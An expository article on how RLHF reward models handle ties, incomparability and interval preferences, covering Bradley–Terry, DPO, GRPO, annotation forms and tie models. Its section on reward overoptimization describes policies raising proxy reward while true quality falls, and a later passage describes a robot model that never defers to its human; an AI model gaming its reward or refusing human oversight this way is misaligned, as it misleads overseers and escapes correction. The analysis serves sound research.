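# Reward and ranking models that represent ties, incomparability and interval-valued preferences

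## What a single score assumes, and what ties, incomparability and abstention mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human or automated judgements to score responses to prompts. Developers of language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model's scores.

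Most reward models give each response a single number. One of two different numbers is always larger, so the model ranks practically every pair of responses, whether or not anyone's judgement supports the ranking. Judges sometimes find two responses equally good, and sometimes they can't say which is better but wouldn't call them equal either. Nobody has ever been asked about most pairs. Some methods try to leave such pairs open, for instance by giving ties their own probability, letting a ranker abstain, or putting a lower and an upper bound on each reward. Much of this work is motivated by the hope that a policy will then have fewer false rankings to exploit, which has to be tested empirically.

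### From comparisons to scores

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns strengths into scores that can take any value, and for two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ the model becomes

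$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 between two options' scores means each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The two options' chances of winning always sum to one, so a draw has zero probability. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) mentions extensions that allow ties, which date back to the 1960s.

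To get a reward model out of this, developers typically take a language model and add a small linear layer that reads its internal state at the last token and outputs one number. The training data are pairs in which a judge chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, and the loss on each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the other. It never reaches zero, so a single label always pushes the two scores further apart, and only contrary labels or limits on the network and its training restrict the gap. Judges often also express how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes that the most common practice is to keep only "chosen" and "rejected".

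When a judge ranks more than two responses, the Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to the whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the responses, then the best of the remainder. For three responses,

$$P(a \succ b \succ c) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}+e^{r_c}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_b}+e^{r_c}}.$$

With two responses, only one factor remains, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The early Starling models used a loss of this kind. For InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, OpenAI instead split each ranking of four to nine responses into all its pairs.

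### Only differences count

Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the likelihood of the data, so no number of comparisons can determine the constant. In the Bradley–Terry formula the constant cancels in the subtraction, and in Plackett–Luce it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, $e^{c(x)}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent functions lead to the same optimal policy under the usual training objective.

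Shifting all the scores by the same amount is the only change that leaves the predicted preference probabilities the same. Doubling every score, for example, turns a 73% preference into an 88% one, a difference that can be detected in the data. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) therefore make too strong a claim when they call the reward "scale-free" in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

A pairwise loss thus doesn't define how a score of 4 on one prompt compares with a score of 2 on another. In trained networks, the constant added to each prompt's scores still carries some information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses to many prompts, kept the top-scoring 30%, and then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the mean score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction preserves every within-prompt ranking, but on the HelpSteer dataset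 it lowered the rated helpfulness of the selected set for all six reward models in the core analysis, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six were trained only on pairwise preferences, and two of those three had the largest drops. However, a pairwise loss doesn't guarantee that the constant will be useful in other models, so anyone who wants to put an absolute threshold or bound on a reward has to fix the zero point by some other means.

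Within a prompt, a single score makes a stronger assumption, that differences add up. The log-odds of a preference with probability $P$ are $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Cyclic preferences break this rule, but preferences with a consistent order can break it too, and the fitted scores may then contradict that order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which A beats B with log-odds ε, A beats C with ε, and B beats C with 5ε, where ε is small. The pairwise results put A first, B second and C last. With equal weight on each pair, though, the best-fitting scores are about 8ε/3 for A, 10ε/3 for B and 0 for C. B ends up above A, the one response that beats it, because B's large margin over C raises its score.

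*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a related complaint that the fitted score drops the variation in judgements. Some prompts are much harder to evaluate than others, and using one Bradley–Terry model for all of them is a bit like using one rating system for chess, Go and poker.

### What training does with the scores

The standard objective trades reward against distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the language model as it stood before this stage:

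$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a normalizing sum $Z(x)$, so any difference in reward between two responses shifts their relative probability. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their scores differ by 0.5, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring one by $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, although the reward model implies only a 62% chance that it is preferred.

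Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the closed form around, so that the policy itself defines a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula for the reason given above. The rest, the implicit reward, goes into the pairwise loss, and training adjusts the policy directly on the chosen and rejected responses. DPO therefore keeps all the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, including that there are no ties.

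Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does use a reward model. For each prompt the policy generates a group of $G$ responses (64 in the original experiments), the reward model scores them, and each response gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The advantage is a signed number that sets how far the update raises or lowers the probability of a response. It is positive for a response that scores above the group's average and negative for one that scores below it. GRPO subtracts that average from each score, so a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels out.

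Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale. Four responses with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 give the same advantages, even though the reward model's preference probabilities within that group are all within one percentage point of 50%. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which *OR Else* (2026) explains is meant to prevent division by a zero or near-zero deviation. A constant small enough for that purpose has little effect at a spread of 0.01. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. Near-ties then produce small updates, but some prompts where only a few responses succeed get less weight.

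### Reward overoptimization

Reward overoptimization is a policy's gain in modelled reward while the quality the reward stands for stalls or falls. (Some definitions require an actual fall.) The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In those experiments a fixed "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges, and the policy trained against a proxy that had learned from the gold model's labels. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

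$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where α and β are now fitted constants that depend on the size of the proxy and of its dataset. The curve rises, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and comes down again. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but brought no measurable improvement in gold reward, so in that setup the penalty bought no extra quality for the same amount of drift.

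The problem persists without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO-style methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

How much optimization a reward model can bear depends on how many comparisons went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the expected gain in true reward cannot exceed

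$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is here the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Past the point where $K$ matches the logarithm, further optimization can't be relied on to buy anything real. The logarithm is a harsh master: ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The proof treats true rewards as independent draws, so a response that appears in no comparison keeps the average expected reward whatever score the proxy gives it. Actual reward models generalize between similar responses, which the theory captures only crudely. The predicted shape still fitted well (R² between 97% and 99%) when the researchers trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

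### Four kinds of order

A single score per response can express only some kinds of ranking. The table lists kinds of order from strictest to loosest, and each kind includes the ones above it as special cases.

| Order | What it requires | Numbers that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Total order | Of any two different items, one is above the other | One score per item, no two equal |
| Weak order | Items may tie; two items that tie with a third also tie with each other | One score per item, equal scores possible |
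| Interval order | If A is above B and C is above D, then A is above D or C is above B | A lower and an upper bound per item |
| Partial order | If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C; any pair may stay unranked | For example, several scores per item |

An interval order arises from interval dominance, the rule that ranks one item above another only if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. The interval-order condition in the table follows from this rule. Suppose A's lower bound exceeds B's upper bound, and C's lower bound exceeds D's upper bound. The higher of A's and C's lower bounds then exceeds both B's and D's upper bounds.

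Being unranked differs from being tied. Suppose A has the interval from 2 to 3, B from 0.5 to 2.5, and C from 0 to 1. B overlaps with both A and C, so it is unranked against each, but A is clearly above C. If "unranked" meant "equal", A and C would both equal B and would therefore have to equal each other.

### What a probability near one half can hide

If a reward model puts the chance that A beats B at 50%, at least four different situations could explain that number, and they can occur together.

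In a tie, judges consider A and B equally good. If the interface or the data format requires a winner, they pick at random and the labels split evenly. Aouad and colleagues did the same with simulated judges in their noiseless experiments, using a coin flip to label any pair with exactly equal gold rewards.

Two responses are incomparable when neither is better and they aren't equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) calls such options "incommensurable" and takes an example from Sartre, in which a student has to choose between fighting with the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He might know exactly what each choice would achieve and still find neither better. Such a case violates Completeness, the axiom of decision theory that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. A single reward function presupposes Completeness, so it can't represent his predicament.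 Some philosophers hold that hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better. Wang considers this a minority view and rejects it without arguing the case. The dispute matters to anyone building a dataset because, on the minority view, better information would in principle settle every such pair.

Two scores may lie close together only because the model has too little data, for example when nobody has compared A with B or with similar responses. The scores could just as easily have landed far apart, because the loss separates the scores in a labelled pair even when there is only one label, and the network extrapolates on unfamiliar responses. A confident probability therefore does not prove that the evidence is good, and a wide gap based on weak evidence is probably more dangerous than a narrow one for a policy in training. When the evidence is too weak, the model should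 abstain, which means declining to rank the pair. Unlike a tie or an incomparability, which is part of what the judges think, an abstention reflects the model's lack of evidence, and more labels may remove it.

An average of 50% can also come from disagreement, when half of the judges firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B. Pairwise data can conceal this completely. Suppose half of the judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each pair then splits evenly, just as it would if every judge ranked the responses at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because B always comes second when the judges are polarized. Raheja and Pochhi cite a general result by Qin and colleagues that the mixture of judges is not identifiable from pairwise preferences alone, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. In the three-response example,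 it would also help to record who made each judgement and to show every judge all three pairs.

### A, A+ and B

The small-improvement test is philosophers' standard way of telling a tie from incomparability. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a short story and gets two answers. Answer A is blunt and thorough, answer B is encouraging but covers less, and a judge prefers neither. Correcting a wrong page reference in A then produces A+, which the judge prefers to A.

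A+ is A with a corrected page reference. If A and B were tied, A+ should beat B, because it improves on an answer exactly as good as B. If the judge still has no preference between A+ and B, the original answers were incomparable, and the correction did not settle how much bluntness is worth.

A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent the second outcome. Suppose judges prefer A+ to A in 95% of comparisons, because the correction is obvious, but split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. Under the additive rule, an even split between A and B means that A+ should beat B as often as it beats A, so no set of scores fits the data exactly. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the maximum-likelihood scores are about 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A. The model then predicts that judges prefer A+ to B 66% of the time and B to A 66% of the time, although they split evenly on both pairs.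 It also predicts that they prefer A+ to A only 79% of the time, instead of 95%. If a GRPO group consisted of just A and B, their advantages would be −1 and +1, and the update would push the policy from bluntness towards encouragement even though judges split evenly between the two responses.

The test can't distinguish incomparability from disagreement between judges, because judges who favour encouragement will still choose B over A+ and the even split will remain. A small improvement also won't settle the question when there is little data. A split that remains therefore rules out a plain tie, but telling the other explanations apart takes repeated judgements from known judges.

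Intervals can fail to represent a judge's preferences when the other answer is improved as well. Let B+ be B with a typing error removed, and suppose that the judge prefers B+ to B but has no preference between B+ and A, or between A+ and B. Because A+ is above A and B+ is above B, an interval order would have to place either A+ above B or B+ above A. No choice of lower and upper bounds can therefore reproduce this judge's preferences under interval dominance, but two scores per answer can. Suppose A scores 3 for thoroughness and 1 for encouragement, B scores 1 and 3, and each improvement adds 0.2 to the answer's higher score. Pareto dominance ranks one answer above another only when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Under this rule, A+ ranks above A, B+ ranks above B, and no other pair is ranked.

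## Collecting judgements that allow "equal" and "cannot compare"

A reward model can use a judge's reasons for not ranking a pair only if the annotation form lets the judge record them. There are five main formats, which developers can combine, for instance by putting a tie option in the middle of a graded scale.

| Format | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between A and B | Which way the judge leans, however slightly | Whether the choice was firm, faint or a coin flip |
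| A, B or "tie" | That neither answer came out ahead | The reason: equal quality, conflicting merits or too little information |
| A, B, "tie" or "cannot compare" | A refusal to rank, kept apart from equality | Whether the merits conflict or the judge simply couldn't tell |
| Graded strength ("slightly better", "much better") | The direction and rough size of a preference | A common scale, since one judge's "slightly" may be another's "much" |
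| A range for each answer instead of a point rating | How unsure the judge is about each answer | Which answer the judge prefers when the ranges overlap |

### "Tie" and "can't tell" in 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) offered separate "tie" and "can't tell" options in an early experiment on learning rewards from human comparisons, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers stored each preference or tie as a pair of weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$. A preference put all the weight on the chosen clip, and a tie gave each clip one half. They left "can't tell" answers out of the database.

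With $P$ for the predicted chance that the first clip wins, the loss on one comparison was

$$-\mu(1)\log P - \mu(2)\log(1-P).$$

For a tie this is smallest at $P = 1/2$, so a tie pulls the predicted rewards of the two clips together. An omitted comparison has no effect on them. Omitting such a pair keeps a false "equal" out of the training data, but the reward predictor still scores both clips and so ranks a pair that the judge declined to rank.

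The paper calls the omitted clips "incomparable", but the contractors' instructions suggest something closer to a lack of evidence. Contractors were to click "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. According to the instructions for one task, this would happen often because the pendulum would be off the screen. Merits also had little chance to conflict. For a hopping robot, for example, moving to the right came first and height counted only as a tiebreaker. These data therefore provide little evidence about how often people find two options incomparable in the sense of the small-improvement test.

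### What recent datasets offer

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs of language model responses judged by over 6,400 annotators. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a six-point scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no option for "equal". Annotators could also mark that neither response was valid, and a single such mark removed the pair. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed best, discarded the pair if these differed by more than 2 points, and rounded their average to a whole number.

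Some pairs in the release have an overall score of 0, written as A = B in the paper, although annotators could not rate two responses as equal. Under these rules, a 0 arises only from mild disagreement, when two annotators slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other. Wang and colleagues excluded these pairs when they trained their reward models.

The annotators' employer may also affect the scores. Most scores lay near −2 or 2 in the parts of the dataset that Scale AI's annotators judged, whereas they clustered around 0 in the multilingual part, which the firm Translated handled. The researchers suspect that the two firms train annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality.

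*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a public dataset of 119,890 judgements from 23,404 people in the US and UK. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice, then answered five questions with "A better", "tie" or "B better".

Two other papers give figures for comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, where one answer drew on stored facts about them and the other didn't. *DIAL* (2026), a study of language models as judges, counts the human labels in samples from three older datasets.

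| Judgements | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE, overall winner | Tie | 10% |
| HUMAINE, trust, ethics and safety | Tie | 65% |
| Answers with and without memory | About the same | 18% |
| Chatbot Arena sample | Tie | 11% |
| Chatbot Arena sample | Both bad | 19% |
| MT-Bench | Tie | 30% |
| PandaLM | Tie | 11% |

The 65% probably includes many cases where the rater lacked the evidence to judge. Petrova and colleagues suggest that open-ended conversations seldom reveal differences in trust and safety. Someone who has asked two models about recipes has seen little of either one's ethics, and without a "can't tell" button, their only honest answer is "tie".

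Tie rates also depend on which models are paired. HUMAINE's sampling algorithm favoured match-ups with an uncertain result, which are likely to produce ties. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the median tie rate there was 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models, but 21.1% for closely matched pairs.

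"Both bad" is a different kind of judgement, because a voter can find two answers unacceptable and still think one of them less bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of votes for a winner fell and the share of ties stayed steady. Counting "both bad" as a tie is therefore likely to lose rankings that the same voters would have supplied a year earlier. The annotation form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a tie button and an instruction not to force a preference, but it combines "both bad" with "cannot judge", so a firm verdict is recorded in the same way as no verdict.

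Even when judges can decline to rank, researchers often discard those answers. The French government's arena, Compar:IA, lets users declare a tie, but *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) dropped all ties before its analysis. *DIAL* excluded them because its model handles only two outcomes, although counting each tie as half a win for each side led to the same qualitative conclusions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 clear preferences out of 821 judgements for its reward model.

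### Grades, points and ranges

*Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the labels 0, 0.5 and 1 with a graded scale that allows any number from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 is still as ambiguous as a tie button, because a judge who enters it may think the options are equal or may not know which is better.

Rating each answer on its own creates a different problem, because a coarse scale produces ties between answers that the judge doesn't consider equal. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) treats a five-point rating as a utility rounded up to the next whole number, so answers worth 1.1 and 1.9 both get a 2. Rounding can also reverse the order of two systems' averages. Suppose system X always writes answers worth 1.9, while half of Y's answers are worth 1.1 and half are worth 2.1. X's average utility is 1.9 and Y's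 is 1.6, but X's mean rating is 2 and Y's is 2.5.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had people judge stories written by humans and by GPT-3 models of different sizes. Based on earlier work, they expected five results. Five-point ratings reproduced two of them, while all five appeared when annotators instead estimated the probability that they would prefer one system's stories to another's.

A judge who is unsure of a score could give a range, such as "between 2 and 4". If the ranges for two answers don't overlap, the answer with the higher range ranks first by interval dominance. If they do overlap, the judge may still have a preference. In the previous section's example of feedback on a short story, A+ is answer A with one page reference corrected. A judge who doesn't know how much bluntness is worth might give both answers a range from 2 to 4, while being certain that A+ is better. The doubt about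 bluntness affects both answers equally and would cancel out in a direct comparison, so a form that collects ranges should collect comparisons too. Ranges from different judges are also hard to combine, because people can use the same scale differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make this point about ordinary ratings, where one person may stay between 0 and 10 on a scale of 100 and another between 90 and 100.

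### How forced choice makes a rational judge look noisy

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) objects to forced choice on more basic grounds. It considers a fully rational judge who has two utilities, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, say for thoroughness and encouragement. If $x$ is better on one and $y$ on the other, the judge finds them incomparable. If the judge must still pick a winner, they have to weigh the two utilities, and the paper assumes that the weight $w$ on the first varies from one occasion to the next.

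Write $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ for the lead of $x$ over $y$ on the two utilities. The judge picks $x$ whenever $w\Delta_1 + (1-w)\Delta_2$ is positive. If $w$ has mean $t$ and a small standard deviation $\tau$, then

$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\Delta_1 + (1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the average lead of $x$, and the denominator acts as noise. It grows when the two utilities pull in opposite directions.

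Suppose $t = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, and $x$ leads by 2 on thoroughness but trails by 1.8 on encouragement. Its average lead is 0.1, and the judge picks it about 60% of the time. If $x$ instead leads by 0.15 on one and 0.05 on the other, the average lead is again 0.1, but the judge picks it every time. An observer who assumes a single utility and a constant error rate would think the judge had been careless with the first pair.

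The mistake can stop a robot from deferring to the human it assists. In the paper's model, the robot can act, do nothing, or let the human decide. If it is certain what the human wants and believes that the human sometimes errs, deferring can only make the outcome worse, so it never defers. Once the human can answer "incomparable", a rational human no longer looks error-prone, and no other action dominates deferring.

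Benavoli and colleagues go further than their proof when they conclude that the current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start". The random weights are their assumption about how people choose, though they also point to other mechanisms with a similar effect. In the example above, forced choice still gets the direction right on average but distorts the size of the gap. A Bradley–Terry model would put the first pair only about 0.4 apart and push the second as far apart as training allows, although the average lead is the same in both. Policy training acts on those gaps, so the distortion matters, but the problem is more limited than "flawed from the start" suggests.

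In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang argues that behavioural data rarely distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. For example, someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only after long thought, and the choice looks the same in each case.

He also doubts that an extra button would help much. He says most people don't have the concept of incommensurability, and a small group of experts who do would be unrepresentative. Benavoli and colleagues propose a form on which the judge may return both options. This gives some support to his doubts, because a judge in their models may return both either when the utilities conflict or when a single utility differs by too little to notice.

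### The case for forcing a choice

People who feel undecided often have a slight preference, which a forced choice records but a tie option may hide. HUMAINE's participants called 65% of comparisons on trust and safety a tie, yet they named an overall winner in 90% of cases.

Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split by two standard errors takes about 400 judgements of the same pair, but a pair in HelpSteer3-Preference gets three to five. Forced choice is therefore useful mainly when a reward model can pool many similar pairs.

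Weak preferences may also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side again in 74% of the comparisons they had first rated "much better" and 59% of those they had rated "slightly better". The second figure is based on only 29 comparisons, and a change to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, so the slight preferences could still be real.

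The other argument is that annotators can choose "can't tell" to avoid the work of reading two long answers closely. In 2017 the Atari contractors were told to minimize that response unless they were truly confused, presumably for this reason. If annotators opt out mostly on hard prompts, dropping those judgements leaves mostly easy comparisons, and the reward model has little guidance on the hard prompts, where it needs it most.

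### Asking a second question

A form can meet most of these concerns by asking in two steps. The judge first chooses A, B or "no preference". A judge who chooses "no preference" then gives a reason: the answers are equally good, each is better in a different way, or there isn't enough to go on. These descriptions are easier to understand than the word "incommensurable". A final question, "Which would you pick if you had to?", records any leaning separately from firm preferences. The form should ask separately whether an answer is acceptable at all and store the date with the response, since Chen and colleagues found that this standard drifts.

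Every answer should take about the same effort, so that annotators don't opt out to save work. HelpSteer3-Preference required a justification of one or two sentences for each choice, and the same rule could apply to "no preference". Including a few pairs with an obvious winner would reveal which annotators still opt out by habit.

Having judges repeat comparisons without seeing their earlier judgements helps to check their stated reasons. If each judge keeps choosing the same answer but different judges choose different ones, the judges disagree. A judge who switches sides on every kind of pair is probably careless. A judge who switches only when the two answers have opposite strengths is more likely to be torn, and this is the pattern that Benavoli and colleagues' model predicts.

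The small-improvement test can serve as a stricter follow-up, but it requires one edit and two more comparisons per pair. If annotators report no preference on 10% of 1,000 pairs, the test adds 100 edits and 200 comparisons. At HUMAINE's rate of 65%, it would add 650 edits and 1,300 comparisons, so a large project would probably run it only on a sample.

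## Fitting comparison models that give ties a probability

Bradley–Terry gives ties zero probability, so when annotators can answer "tie", developers who use it must discard each tie, pick a winner at random, or count the tie as half a win for each side. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) extended the model to give ties their own probability. Each response still has a single score, and one extra parameter controls how often ties occur.

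### Two ways to make room for a tie

Bradley–Terry can describe a judge with noisy perception. The judge perceives the score gap $d = r_A - r_B$ plus random noise from a logistic distribution, and picks A if the total is positive. Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges can't detect small differences, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They therefore added a threshold, $\log\theta$, where θ is at least 1. The judge picks A if the perceived gap is above $\log\theta$, picks B if it is below $-\log\theta$, and otherwise declares a tie. In terms of the strengths $p_A = e^{r_A}$ and $p_B = e^{r_B}$,

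$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d - \log\theta) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + \theta p_B}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{p_B}{p_B + \theta p_A},$$

and the tie takes what is left:

$$P(A \sim B) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,p_A p_B}{(p_A + \theta p_B)(p_B + \theta p_A)}.$$

At θ = 1, ties have zero probability and the model is Bradley–Terry. Two equally strong responses tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$, which is 1/3 at θ = 2 and 1/2 at θ = 3.

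Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds of choosing A over B to equal the ratio of their strengths, $p_A/p_B$. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Together these conditions determine the model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + \delta\sqrt{p_A p_B}}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = \frac{\delta\sqrt{p_A p_B}}{p_A + p_B + \delta\sqrt{p_A p_B}}.$$

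Two equally strong responses tie with probability $\delta/(2+\delta)$, and setting δ = 0 recovers the Bradley–Terry model. Sources scale this parameter differently. Here δ is the weight on the geometric mean, as in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019). Chen, Yang and colleagues write the weight as 2ν, so their ν = 1 corresponds to δ = 2.

Suppose A has strength 4 and B has strength 1. Under Rao–Kupper with θ = 2, A wins with probability 4/(4+2) = 2/3 and B with probability 1/(1+8) = 1/9, which leaves 2/9 for a tie. Under Davidson with δ = 1, the weights on A, B and a tie are 4, 1 and 2. Both settings give equally strong responses a one-third chance of a tie, so the comparison is fair. The true gap in log strength is log 4, or 1.39. The last two columns show the gap that Bradley–Terry would learn from unlimited data if a developer dropped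 the ties or settled each one with a coin flip.

| Model | A wins | B wins | Tie | Odds of A over B | Gap, ties dropped | Gap, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 6 to 1 | 1.79 | 1.25 |
| Davidson, δ = 1 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 0.92 |

Davidson's model satisfies Luce's axiom because the odds remain 4 to 1 whatever the value of δ. The Rao–Kupper model violates it because the odds depend on θ as well as on the strengths. The threshold turns a larger share of the wins of B, the weaker response, into ties, because B wins only when the noise exceeds A's lead plus the threshold.

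Developers commonly discard ties, and the effect therefore depends on which model describes the judges better. If judges behave as Davidson assumed, discarding ties wastes data but doesn't distort the scores, because the remaining comparisons follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Under Rao and Kupper's assumptions, discarding ties exaggerates the gaps between scores. Pairs with very unequal strengths can help show which assumption is closer to the truth. At strengths of 100 and 1, the Rao–Kupper model above predicts ties in 1.5% of comparisons and the Davidson model in 9%.

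Firth and colleagues point out that, for any δ, if every pair of items is compared equally often, the fitted scores in Davidson's model rank the items in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. They also extend the model to larger groups, where a three-way tie gets a weight proportional to the cube root of the product of the three strengths. Annotators can then rank a list and leave some items tied.

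### Chatbots tie more often in some pairings than in others

In both models, the chance of a tie depends only on the score gap, so two pairs with the same gap should tie equally often. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, using 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots. Of these votes, 20.4% were ties. When all pairs shared one tie parameter, both models had errors above 10% on tie outcomes.

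Ameli and colleagues then gave each pair its own tie parameter, the sum of a contribution from each of the two chatbots. Errors on ties fell by two orders of magnitude. However, the version they feature has 20 tie parameters per chatbot, or 2,580 in all, for 3,455 pairs, so a close fit is unsurprising. The top of the ranking hardly changed between comparison models.

The failure of the single parameter is the more informative result, because it means that closeness in overall quality can't be the only reason people answer "tie". Some pairs of chatbots may attract prompts that are harder to judge, or have strengths that are harder to weigh against each other, but we can't tell which from the votes.

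### What forced choices do to the gaps

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, asked what goes wrong when judges would have declared ties but the form made them choose. They assumed that judges follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick at random when they would have declared a tie. Bradley–Terry then fits a wrong gap, $\hat d$, even with unlimited data:

$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1 + \theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

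The added term always has the opposite sign to $d$, so every gap shrinks. At θ = 5, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.58. The order of the responses stays the same, but policy training also uses the size of the gap. At β = 0.1, this reduction of 0.42 changes the optimal policy's preference between two responses by a factor of about 65.

This is a bias only if the goal is to estimate the Rao–Kupper scores. The fitted Bradley–Terry model still predicts the forced choices correctly for any pair, but it misestimates the strength of preference as defined by a particular theory of how judges perceive differences.

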